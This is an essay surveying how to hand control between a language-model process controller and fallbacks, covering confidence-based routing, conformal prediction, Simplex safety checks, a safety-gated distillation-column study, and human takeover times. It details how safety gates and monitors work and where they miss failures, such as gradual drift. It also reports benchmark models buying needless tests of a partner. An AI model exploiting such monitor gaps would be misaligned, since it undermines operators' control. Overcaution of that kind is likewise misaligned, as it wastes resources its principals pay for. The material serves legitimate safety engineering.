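Random handovers alone produced between 57% and 79% of each improvement, because the stronger model does better on most steps. The signal's own contribution is smaller and less certain. It added 9 points for StepGate, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 18.8, and 3.8 points on ReDAct's household tasks, or about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent. However, Piatrashyn and colleagues report that the signal beat random handover in every combination of models they tried, which makes a real effect more likely.

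The savings are clearer. With a 480-billion-parameter model as the fallback, ReDAct completed 79.0% of household tasks for about $15, while the large model alone completed 79.3% for about $52. The grid results show, however, that ReDAct did not match the stronger model everywhere.

StepGate also did 12 points better (interval 2 to 22) than a router that picked one model for the whole task at the start and sent the same share of actions to the stronger model. This is the best evidence in either study for choosing the model again at every step.

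In the household tasks, ReDAct's handovers came mostly late in the episode, because the small model became uncertain only after it had already gone wrong. A large model can sometimes still recover at that point, but it might not have time to when controlling something slow, such as a tank that needs twenty minutes to cool. The handovers also changed the situations the small model met afterwards, so the actual number of calls differed somewhat from the planned five. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest recalibrating during a trial run with handovers switched on.

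A fixed share is practical because the signal only has to rank steps correctly. ReDAct's average token probability isn't the probability of any stated outcome, and one version of StepGate's regression had a calibration error of 0.21, which would make it useless with a cost threshold of 0.04. But a fixed share doesn't account for whether a handover is worthwhile. When Younesi gave StepGate a better small model, that model succeeded on 88.5% of single-step tasks against 92.3% for the stronger one, so there was little to gain from handing over. A program aiming to hand over half the steps kept doing so anyway and reached 90.4%, while random handover reached 90.8%.

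### Thresholds that depend on the action

The threshold should vary with the cost of failure, which differs between actions. With the other numbers unchanged, the program should hand over control when the failure probability exceeds 0.31 if a failure costs 10, and when it exceeds 0.013 if a failure costs 1,000. In a plant, the program could reasonably accept a doubtful change in the feed rate but reject an equally doubtful change in temperature near the end of a batch.

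StepGate sorts calls into four levels of risk. The lowest level covers calls that only read data, such as searching a calendar. The second covers changes that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email, and the third covers changes that other people see, such as sending it. The highest covers permanent deletion. The level depends on the details of the call as well as the tool, since the same command may delete one file or a thousand. At the third and fourth levels, StepGate changes the thresholds so that more calls go to checking or to the stronger model.

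On 52 single-step tasks, StepGate carried out a wrong action with visible consequences twice, compared with eight times for the small model alone. Most of that improvement can't come from the risk levels, because when Younesi removed them from the regression and kept the share of handovers the same, task success didn't change and the number of these wrong actions rose by one. None of the tasks involved permanent deletion, so the test provides little evidence about the actions for which the levels matter most. For now, the argument for varying the threshold is based on the arithmetic.

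### Fixing the failure rate

A designer can also choose an acceptable failure rate and accept as many handovers as that requires. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language model planners with KnowNo, a system in which a robot asks a person for help. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, the method that sets the width of a forecast range from past errors, to set the size of a list of possible actions.

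The model writes four candidate next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the probability it gives each option's letter is that option's score. Beforehand, the researchers collect $N$ example situations with known correct answers and record $1-g$ for each, where $g$ is the score of the correct option. They sort these values in increasing order and call the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ $\hat q$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable failure rate. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least $1-\hat q$. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

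With 400 examples and $\epsilon=0.25$, $\hat q$ is the 301st value. If that value is 0.7, options scoring 0.3 or more stay on the list. If the plant's model gave 0.50 to a target of 80 degrees, 0.35 to 82 and less to everything else, two options would remain and the program would ask.

The list contains the correct option with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, so the task succeeds at least that often if the person always picks the correct option when it is listed. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the lowest score that the correct option received at any step. The same lower bound on success then applies to the whole task, even if the steps are not independent.

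The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be calibrated. When the researchers replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, whose answers favoured certain letters regardless of content, plans still succeeded 87% of the time against a target of 85%. But the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The poorer signal led to more questions rather than more failures, which is preferable if someone is available to answer.

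It does require other things:

- New situations must come from the same source as the examples.
- The person must answer correctly.
- The text given to the model must describe everything relevant in the scene.
- The robot must be able to carry out the action it chose.

The stuck thermometer would violate the third condition, because the text would describe a normal tank.

In the main multi-step experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food by preferences it only partly knew. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, the robot succeeded in 74%, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The guarantee covers all trials together and allows a quarter of them to fail, so the 8% that ran without a question could all have failed without violating it. An owner who wants to know how well the model does when nobody steps in needs to measure that separately.

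KnowNo also doesn't account for whether a question is worth the interruption. The robot asks whenever two options remain, even if both are harmless or the person is busy. KnowNo also has to score every option, which Piatrashyn and colleagues point out takes a lot of computation when there are many. The plant would have to reduce its possible targets to a short list. Each batch has 96 decisions, and the correct option has to stay on the list for all of them, so the threshold would probably be so low that the program asked almost every time.

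Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used a one-billion-parameter model to choose among six moves in a small grid world. With a target of 95% and no extra training, all six moves stayed on the list at every step, so the model did nothing to narrow the choice. Ordinary training on correct moves reduced the share of steps with a question to 12.7%. Adding a penalty for wrong moves that stay on the list alongside the correct one reduced it further to 9.7%, and the share of missions completed without any question rose from 41% to 50%.

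Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task. The penalty helped more when the target was lower. It cut questions from 3.7% to 1.0% of steps at the 85% target, but only from 14.4% to 13.3% at the 96% target. All the trained versions also exceeded their targets, with 98.7% of missions correct at the 95% target, so some of the remaining questions were unnecessary.

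Wang and colleagues also tested the trained models, without recalibrating, on 80 missions with new objects and a different layout. The new missions violated the assumption behind the guarantee, but 98.1% succeeded, with questions at 6% of steps. The new grid was smaller, which may have made the missions easier. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one change, and results could differ under a harder one.

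Asking for help can break the assumption that new situations resemble the calibration examples. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this problem for vehicles or robots that plan around one another. When a controller acts on its conformal forecasts, it changes how the others behave, so the data behind the forecasts no longer fit. The paper proposes alternating between collecting data and recalibrating until the results stabilize. In the plant, engineers could do this by recalibrating on batches collected with handovers switched on, provided they also replay a sample of the handed-over decisions through the model.

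### Who should apply the rule

In all of these systems, a program compares a number with a threshold. A designer could instead describe the costs to a language model and let it decide when to rely on another component, check it or take over. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models in this role.

One study uses 324 scenarios in which a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row. The prompt states the costs and how the partner's performance behaves, so one can calculate the exact best choice at every point by working backwards from the last decision. A model earns credit for becoming more cautious after a failure only when the extra caution is the better choice.

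| Model | Scenarios with all three decisions optimal |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% |

The best model was nearly perfect, so language models can do the task. The others mostly went wrong in a few recognisable ways, one of which was buying unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to skip an optional test of the partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests in total, and 61 of these would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and was worth 0.046.

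Some models also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice cost slightly more up front but revealed how good the partner was. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving in all 15, Sonnet in 14, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Yet Sonnet bought the same kind of information in all seven of the scenarios that offered it as an explicit audit. A model like Sonnet in charge of the plant might pay for every available check but never let the controller handle an unusual feed to see how well it does.

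The models usually reacted to evidence in the right direction. In 36 pairs of histories that differed in the partner's record or in how the partner worked, Sonnet changed its choice exactly when it should have. But in five of the pairs, at least one of its choices was wrong. For example, after a partner's success, Sonnet and Gemini chose a stricter contract than they needed, and after a failure they chose an even stricter one.

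In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's condition, so the models only had to choose an action. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier errors but made three new ones. Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. A perfectly calibrated confidence signal in the prompt therefore gave each model a net gain of only one correct decision.

The scenarios were invented and run once each, and the models might do better with a calculator or other tools, which they did not have. But the plant's program already has $p$, $f$ and the costs, and it can compare them in one line of code that gives the same answer every time. A language model could be more useful for estimating $f$. It can read in the log that an unusual feed has arrived and warn that the conventional supervisor's tables may not fit. Engineers would have to test that estimate like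 any other signal, preferably with a different model from the one whose targets are in question.

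## Safety checks that do not depend on confidence

The cost rule hands control to the fallback when the model is too likely to fail. Sometimes a program has to do this even when the model is almost certainly right, because the fallback can't return a tank to safe conditions once it has moved too far from them.

Suppose the conventional supervisor takes eight minutes to stop a rise in temperature, and the rise slows steadily during that time. A tank that is warming by $r$ degrees a minute at the handover then climbs another $4r$ degrees. The supervisor can keep it below 88 degrees only if it takes over while

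$$T+4r<88$$

where $T$ is the current temperature. The states that satisfy this make up the recoverable region. A tank at 84 degrees that is warming by half a degree a minute is inside the region and will peak at 86. If it is warming by one and a half degrees a minute, it is outside and will peak at 90.

The model can be wrong while the tank is safely inside this region. For example, it might misread the production order and set a feed rate meant for another product. The confidence signal is 0.6 and the batch is losing value, but the tank stays at 79 degrees, and the supervisor could take over now or in an hour without risk of overheating.

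The tank can also leave the region when the model is right. Suppose the model is warming the tank quickly at the start of a batch, as it has done hundreds of times, and will slow the heating at its next decision. The confidence signal is 0.99. But the tank is at 85 degrees and warming by a degree a minute, so if the next decision never arrives, the supervisor can't keep it below 88. A program has to check the temperature to catch this problem and the signal to catch the wrong feed rate.

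### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for keeping a system inside a recoverable region is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), it was originally designed to let engineers test new and complex controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers can analyse, and a decision module that chooses between them.

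Nesti and colleagues built one for a pendulum that has to balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network was the high-performance controller, and a standard linear feedback rule was the fallback. The design works as follows:

1. Engineers estimate which states the fallback can bring back to balance. A state $x$ consists of two angles and two speeds.
2. They fit an ellipsoid inside that region, described by $x^\top Px<1$, where $P$ is a fixed matrix. The value of $x^\top Px$ is near 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid.
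3. While the neural network is in control, the decision module computes this value every two milliseconds and hands over to the fallback when it reaches 1.
4. The network gets control back when the value falls below 0.1. The wide gap prevents rapid switching.

The region depends only on the pendulum and the fallback, so it would stay the same if engineers replaced the neural network with a language model or a random number generator.

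Nesti and colleagues point out a flaw in step 3. A single bad command can move the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which it cannot recover before the next check. The guarantee therefore requires the decision module to check the predicted next state instead of the current one. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. No failure of this kind occurred in their tests.

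In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used a margin instead of a prediction to decide when to switch to the fallback. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting positions on 100 random paths and used the results to set the edge of the safe region at 0.681 metres from the path. Because the robot covers 0.05 metres between checks at full speed, they set the switching point at 0.631 metres.

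The same calculation shows that safety checks have to run more often than the model makes decisions. If the tank is warming by a degree a minute, the edge of the recoverable region is at 84 degrees. A program that checks every minute has to hand over at 83. One that checks only when the model makes a new decision, every five minutes, has to hand over at 79, which is below the normal target of 80, so it would take control from the model during every warm-up.

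Jäger and colleagues also required the fallback to keep control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed to settle in the simulations. Switching back and forth between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each one is stable by itself, and a minimum time in control prevents this.

### What the guarantee covers

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, state the assumptions behind a proof of safety:

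- Any action that passes the check really does respect the safety limits.
- There is a set of states in which the fallback always has a safe action, and that action leads to another state in the set.
- The system starts in that set.
- Conditions stay within the range for which engineers verified the check and the fallback.

Every action that takes effect is then safe, because it either passed the check or came from the fallback. For this to hold over a whole run, each of the model's actions must also leave the system in a state from which the fallback has a safe action. Bansal and colleagues explicitly require this only of the fallback's own actions, so a designer has to make the check enforce it for the model's actions.

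Their application, a car that brakes for obstacles, also requires assuming that the sensors work, the brakes respond and the obstacles are stationary. The plant would need similar assumptions about its thermometers, its valves and how fast the tank cools. If the main thermometer sticks at 80 degrees, the program receives $T=80$ and computes $r=0$, so it classifies the tank as safe. The plant's interlock has its own thermometer because a safety condition that doesn't depend on the model still depends on instruments.

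These checks also make assumptions about timing. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network under Linux, whose delays are unpredictable, and put the fallback and the decision module in a separate partition with guaranteed processing time. The decision module also treats a late answer from the network as a fault. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest round trip to the network took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond limit.

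The plant model is probably the weakest assumption. Nesti and colleagues varied their pendulum model's parameters by 5% and found no state on the ellipsoid's edge that the fallback couldn't recover, though they say that such sampling can't prove there is none. In Jäger and colleagues' simulations, the calculated bound failed. They tested two learned controllers, one of which they had deliberately stopped training too early:

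| Controller | Square track: largest deviation | Square track: average speed | Curved track: largest deviation | Curved track: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s | 0.227 m | 0.544 m/s |
| Fully trained, with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s | 0.192 m | 0.543 m/s |
| Badly trained, alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s | 2.875 m | 0.784 m/s |
| Badly trained, with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s | 0.589 m | 0.589 m/s |
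| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s | 0.202 m | 0.498 m/s |

Simplex kept both controllers within the 1-metre limit, but on the square track both exceeded the calculated maximum of 0.681 metres. The random paths used in the analysis had no corners as sharp as the track's. The controllers stayed within the limit only because it left a margin above the calculated maximum.

The table also shows that caution can remove the benefit of the learned controller. On the square track, Simplex was hardly faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. The learned controller did help on the curved track, where the fully trained version was 9% faster than the fallback at about the same deviation.

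The guarantee covers only the limits that someone has written down. A tank could swing between 70 and 86 degrees all day without leaving the recoverable region, but the product would be poor. Simplex proves that the fallback can still step in, but not that the loop is stable while the language model is in control.

### A language model running a distillation column

The closest published counterpart to the invented plant is a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products by boiling it. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (July 2026) had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choose the column's two purity targets every five minutes. The top product should be 99% light component and the bottom product 1%. Changing one purity disturbs the other, which makes the column a standard test for controllers.

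Rosenthal compared four configurations:

- conventional feedback loops (PID control) with fixed targets
- linear model predictive control, which uses a simplified model of the column to plan its moves
- the language model setting the targets for the same kind of predictive controller
- the language model with a safety gate between its targets and the predictive controller

The gate copies the column's current state, applies the proposed targets to the copy and simulates the next 30 minutes, assuming the feed doesn't change. It then checks nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve range. If the simulated column violates any of them, the gate blocks the proposal, uses the last targets it accepted, and logs the constraint and the margin. If it hasn't accepted any targets yet, the run ends.

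Rosenthal scored each run by its accumulated deviation from the two purity specifications, so lower scores are better. The main comparison left out the gate and covered 16 unusual combinations of feed flow and composition. The figures are 95th percentiles of these scores, so they show how large the deviation was in bad runs.

| Task | Language model | Predictive control alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
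| Bring the column to specification from an off-specification start | 58.55 | 162.08 | 0.36 |
| Hold the column at specification after a disturbance | 3.90 | 0.38 | 10.2 |

The language model was nearly three times better at the first task and ten times worse at the second. Rosenthal attributes this to predictive control's linear approximation, which is poor far from specification, where choosing new targets helps, but good near specification, where the language model mostly interferes. At the column's normal operating point, letting the language model set the PID loops' targets produced worse results than leaving them fixed for all four disturbances.

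The language model's advantage on the first task is less certain than its disadvantage on the second. About 416 of its 800 runs on the first task failed to finish, so the runs that did finish may overstate its performance. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, finished only 33 of 800 runs on the first task. On the second task it finished 653 and, like the first model, did worse than predictive control, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0. Rosenthal also didn't test predictive control that adapts its approximation to the operating point, which might do better on the first task.

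### What the gate caught and what it missed

The model's worst failures came from a misunderstanding. The prompt told it to minimise deviation but didn't say from what. After a 20% rise in feed flow, the column drifted off specification, and in about half the runs at two operating points the model moved its targets to follow the drift. The gate limited the damage, but adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt worked better:

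| Operating point | Original prompt: runs that followed the drift | Original prompt: median and worst deviation | With the gate | With the clearer prompt, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High flow, 55% light component | 6 of 10 | 6.40, 11.46 | 0.49, 0.77 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| High flow, 45% light component | 5 of 10 | 2.41, 9.48 | 0.51, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.10 |

The gate missed the start of each drift because every early proposal was only slightly off and the 30-minute simulation showed the column inside all nine limits. The simulation didn't include the model's later proposals, which were the dangerous ones. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted targets had drifted too, so it held the column near a bad state instead of returning it to specification. In one set of runs, the gate also blocked the model's attempts to correct the drift, because the simulation predicted impossible flows.

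The gate checks whether the column will stay within limits under the proposed targets. Unlike a Simplex decision module, it doesn't check whether a fallback could still bring the column back within them. Substituting targets from a conventional controller might have helped, but Rosenthal didn't test this.

In a later set of 250 runs, most of which used the gate, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of those blocks were unrelated to drift. The top product's specification and the gate's upper limit were both 99% purity. After ordinary disturbances, the predictive controller settled 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above the specification, so the simulated column exceeded the limit even when the model had proposed exactly the right targets.

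The gate's blocks changed nothing in 221 cases, because the proposal was already the specification. In 318 cases, they helped by replacing a worse proposal with the specification. The other 51 blocks came at the first decision and ended the run. Fifty of these were at a single operating point, where the specification failed the check every time, although the model had behaved well there without the gate.

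At least 263 of the 318 useful blocks also came from the misplaced limit. In those runs, the gate blocked nearly everything and held the column at specification, which happened to be better than following the model's proposals, so these blocks are little evidence of how well the gate recognises bad targets. Rosenthal proposes setting the specification slightly inside the limit, by at least the controller's normal overshoot, but this too is untested.

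The study is a single-author preprint about one simulated column. The gate's simulation started from an exact copy of the column and used the same equations, so its only errors came from events it didn't predict. A real plant's simulator would also model the chemistry and valves slightly inaccurately, so the gate would miss some violations and raise more false alarms.

Even so, the split results on the two tasks suggest that neither controller should be the default in all conditions. Rosenthal recommends predictive control for ordinary operation and the language model, behind the gate, for bringing the column to specification when it starts far off, but hasn't tested that combination. For the plant, this would mean measuring the performance of both the model and the conventional supervisor in each regime, such as warm-up, steady running and unusual feed. A program could then choose between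 them by regime, without a confidence signal.

### Plans with conditions attached

A model that is slower than the system it controls raises a further problem, since its answer describes a situation that may have passed. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, deal with this for a simulated car on a motorway. A program generates a few possible futures, such as changing lanes or a nearby car cutting in, and the language model picks one as the plan. The plan includes:

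- a time limit
- conditions that must stay true, such as a gap of at least 12 metres to the car in front
- conditions that cancel the plan, such as less than 2 seconds to a collision
- a fallback action

Ordinary code checks the conditions at every step. If the plan has expired or a condition has failed, the car takes a fallback action and the program requests a new plan.

Qiu and Schotten measure success by effective lag, which is the time the model calls take minus the time the plan covers. With GPT-5.4 mini, it fell from 3.07 seconds for one-second plans to −0.01 for four-second plans. The calls took about four seconds either way, so the lag fell only because the plans covered more time. This result shows that a four-second plan lasts long enough to prepare the next one, but not that the plan is still good at the end. Longer plans also slowed the car, from an average of 73 km/h with one-second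 plans to 50 km/h with twelve-second plans.

The experiment doesn't show that the conditions made driving safer. Each setting had ten drives of 20 one-second steps, and the model had no collisions with any plan length. The same model also had no collisions when it chose a new action at every step without a stored plan. A DeepSeek model took 20 seconds to decide each one-second step and still finished every drive safely, so the simulator evidently waited for its answers and didn't test what happens when an answer comes too late.

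The idea still suits the plant, where the old targets currently stay in force after a failed call, however much the tank has changed. The model could instead return a target of 80 degrees for the next half hour, valid only while the feed arrives between 15 and 20 degrees. The conventional supervisor would take over otherwise. A program could check the feed condition every second. But the model could misread the log and write bad conditions, so they can't replace limits set by engineers.

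### Whether safety conditions are enough

A designer could rely on safety checks alone, without a confidence signal. The checks are simple to inspect, don't need hundreds of labelled outcomes and don't need recalibrating when a supplier updates the model. In TrustBench, Sharma and colleagues combined such checks with a confidence signal, and nearly all of the reduction in harmful actions came from the checks.

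But many errors violate no condition that a program can check. Examples are the wrong feed rate at 79 degrees and each small step of the column's drift. In the tests of whether agents stop by themselves, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions conflicted. Cancelling was permitted, and a fixed rule against it would also have blocked customers who wanted to cancel. Only an estimate of whether the model has understood the situation could help in such cases, and the evidence suggests that current signals help only somewhat.

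Conditions can also be too strict. The obstacle detector that Bansal and colleagues started from can't tell lanes apart, so the car brakes for obstacles it would have passed. They therefore let the safety check use the lane boundaries found by the car's neural network. They prove that this keeps the original guarantee as long as the network's lane detection is independent of the obstacle detection being checked. Using an output that feeds into obstacle detection would break the guarantee, because one fault could then cause errors in both the network's obstacle detection and the check.

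Using lane boundaries in the safety check is permitted, but it can make the check less effective. Suppose both lane and obstacle detection fail. Assume that a lane fault causes an accident by itself with probability 0.2, that a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5 when nothing stops the car, and that a lane fault misleads the safety check half the time. The chance of an accident is then 0.6 with no safety check, 0.2 with the original check, and 0.4 with the check that uses lane boundaries. The guarantee still holds, but only because it never covered lane faults.

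### Combining the two

A model's confidence in its targets is not independent of those targets, so it shouldn't loosen a check on them, though it can safely make the check stricter. In the research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose this for large pretrained models under a Simplex design. Rising uncertainty may tighten the operating limits, block individual actions or trigger a handover, but the uncertainty estimate doesn't count as a safety guarantee. They add that a threshold chosen by testing is still empirical evidence, even if engineers have proved the rest of the system correct.

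In the plant, the switching program could apply the rules in this order:

1. If the tank would leave the recoverable region before the next check, hand over immediately, whatever the signal reads.
2. If the model's new targets violate a limit, reject them and tell the model which limit it was. Accept a second answer only if it passes the same check and arrives in time.
3. Otherwise, use the confidence signal to compare the expected costs of the model and the supervisor.
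4. Return control to the model only when the tank is well inside the region, the supervisor has had time to settle it, and the signal is high enough.

A low confidence signal could also widen the margin in rule 1, so that the fallback takes over, for instance, two degrees earlier. The rules may need different fallbacks. The conventional supervisor is suitable when the model has probably misread an order, but a tank near the edge of the region may need full cooling.

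Whether a very high signal should override a condition that often blocks good decisions depends on how much harm the dangerous decisions it lets through could do. Suppose the conditions stop 100 decisions a year, 90 of them needlessly, and the signal is high on 80 of those 90 and on 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. An override would avoid 80 needless handovers, each with a loss of 4 units, for a saving of 320 units, but it would let two dangerous decisions through. It would reduce total losses if each dangerous decision lost less than 160 units, such as a spoiled batch at 100, but not if one could burst the tank.

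A limit that is worth overriding is therefore probably not a safety condition. Rosenthal's column would probably do no harm by making a product that is 99.05% pure instead of 99%, so the purity limit belonged in the cost comparison. When a real safety condition blocks too much, engineers should improve the condition, for example by measuring the tank's cooling rate more accurately.

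## A person as the fallback

Many designs name a person as the fallback, often because no program could do the job. In the plant, an experienced operator can read the log, telephone the laboratory and notice that two thermometers disagree, none of which the conventional supervisor can do. But the argument for switching still requires the operator to do better than the model when the confidence signal is low, and to act in time. That is a lot to expect of someone who has watched the model run the tank well for months.

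### Why better automation makes the operator worse

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this difficulty in process plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But an operator who seldom takes over gets worse at it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. A formerly expert operator who has only watched for a year may control the process like a beginner. If the process then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Abnormal conditions also tend to need unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have faded has to take over when the job requires more skill than usual.

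The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act on an alarm immediately has little information.

Asking the person to watch more closely isn't realistic. According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Good control also hides faults. If the plant's cooling gradually clogs, the fast loop keeps the tank at 80 degrees by opening the valve a little further each hour. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature rises out of control.

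Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training. One suggestion is a short period of manual control in every shift. In the plant, an operator could set the targets for an hour a day, which would reduce output somewhat but would also produce a record of how well operators do. The alternative is to train operators on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, that training has to cover general strategies. Bainbridge advises against keeping operators alert by making the automation fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

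The paper argues from examples and earlier studies and contains no new experiment. Researchers have mostly studied drivers to find out how quickly people take over and what slows them down.

### Takeover times in automated driving

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies of cars that drove themselves until the driver had to step in. Takeover time runs from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72.

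They also compared pairs of conditions within the same studies:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | Larger set of studies |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Larger set of studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | Larger set of studies |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s | Larger set of studies |
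| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | Larger set of studies |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, which isn't necessarily bad. Takeover time measures when the driver first acts, not how well. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of eleven studies by Radlmayr and Bengler, in which more available time was associated with slower but better takeovers. Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another review, by Walch and colleagues, suggested ten. The longest average takeover time in the collection, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't suggest that those drivers failed to respond.

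Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can take much longer than the mean and that collisions come from these outliers. Suppose drivers holding a phone take 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and their times follow the skewed (log-normal) distribution that often fits response times. About 1.3% of them would then need more than ten seconds.

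Real takeovers may well be slower than those in the experiments. Participants who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time, but a driver who hasn't had to take over for months lacks that recent practice. Nearly all of the studies also used simulators, and only five used a real car. The size of some effects is uncertain too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%, but the 0.58-second reduction in the table is only about a fifth of an average takeover.

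### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

A car has to stop waiting for its driver at some point. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the timing for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists:

| Time since the request to take over | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, and suspends films and other distractions on its own screens |
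| At most 4 seconds | Makes the request more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a stopping manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| Any time, after a severe failure | May start the stopping manoeuvre immediately |

At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed travels 361 metres in ten seconds. It then needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the firmest braking normally intended under the regulation for this manoeuvre. The request therefore comes at least 19 seconds and about half a kilometre before the car stops. If the need for the driver is known in advance, for instance at a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough that the car could stop before getting there.

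The car also continually checks whether the driver is available as a fallback. It checks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it prompts the driver to take over. A driver who then takes the wheel gets control only if the system also confirms that they are paying attention. Few control rooms make a comparable check before counting an operator as available.

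These figures come from the version in force since January 2023. The Council of the EU listed further changes to the regulation among the proposals a UN forum might adopt in June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems that month. The FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* by warning against underestimating the demands on users who have to supervise such systems.

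### What carries over to plants and software agents

The number of seconds drivers need to take control doesn't apply to the plant's operator. Most drivers have practised driving for years and can see the relevant scene through the windscreen, while the operator has to reconstruct several hours of a batch from a log and some charts.

The effect of this delay on the plant follows from the earlier condition for a recoverable tank, $T+4r<88$, where $T$ is the temperature and $r$ the warming rate in degrees per minute. Suppose the operator needs $d$ minutes before acting, the tank keeps warming at the same rate meanwhile, and the operator then does as well as the conventional supervisor. The condition becomes

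$$T+(d+4)\,r<88$$

If the tank is warming by half a degree a minute, the supervisor can act at once and prevent overheating from any temperature below 86 degrees. An operator who needs ten minutes can do so only from below 81. If the tank is warming by a whole degree a minute, the operator's limit drops to 74 degrees, which is below the normal target of 80, so even a skilled operator can't protect the tank from overheating during a fast warm-up.

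Bainbridge likewise advises that shutdown should be automatic if it is simple and cheap. She accepts manual shutdown only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

Software agents usually have more time. An agent can keep an email as a draft until the morning, for example. But a person asked to approve step 40 hasn't seen the first 39 steps and has to judge one command without them. Waiting can also cause harm, since an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases can leave both wrong.

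The findings about attention are the most likely to carry over. People respond sooner to a sound than to a silent change on a screen, and more slowly when they are busy or haven't taken over before. Someone who supervises three agents while answering messages has all of these problems if the request to take over is a small icon in a corner.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, of which 1% are bad. The signal flags 90% of the bad decisions and 5% of the good ones.

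| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good decisions | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |

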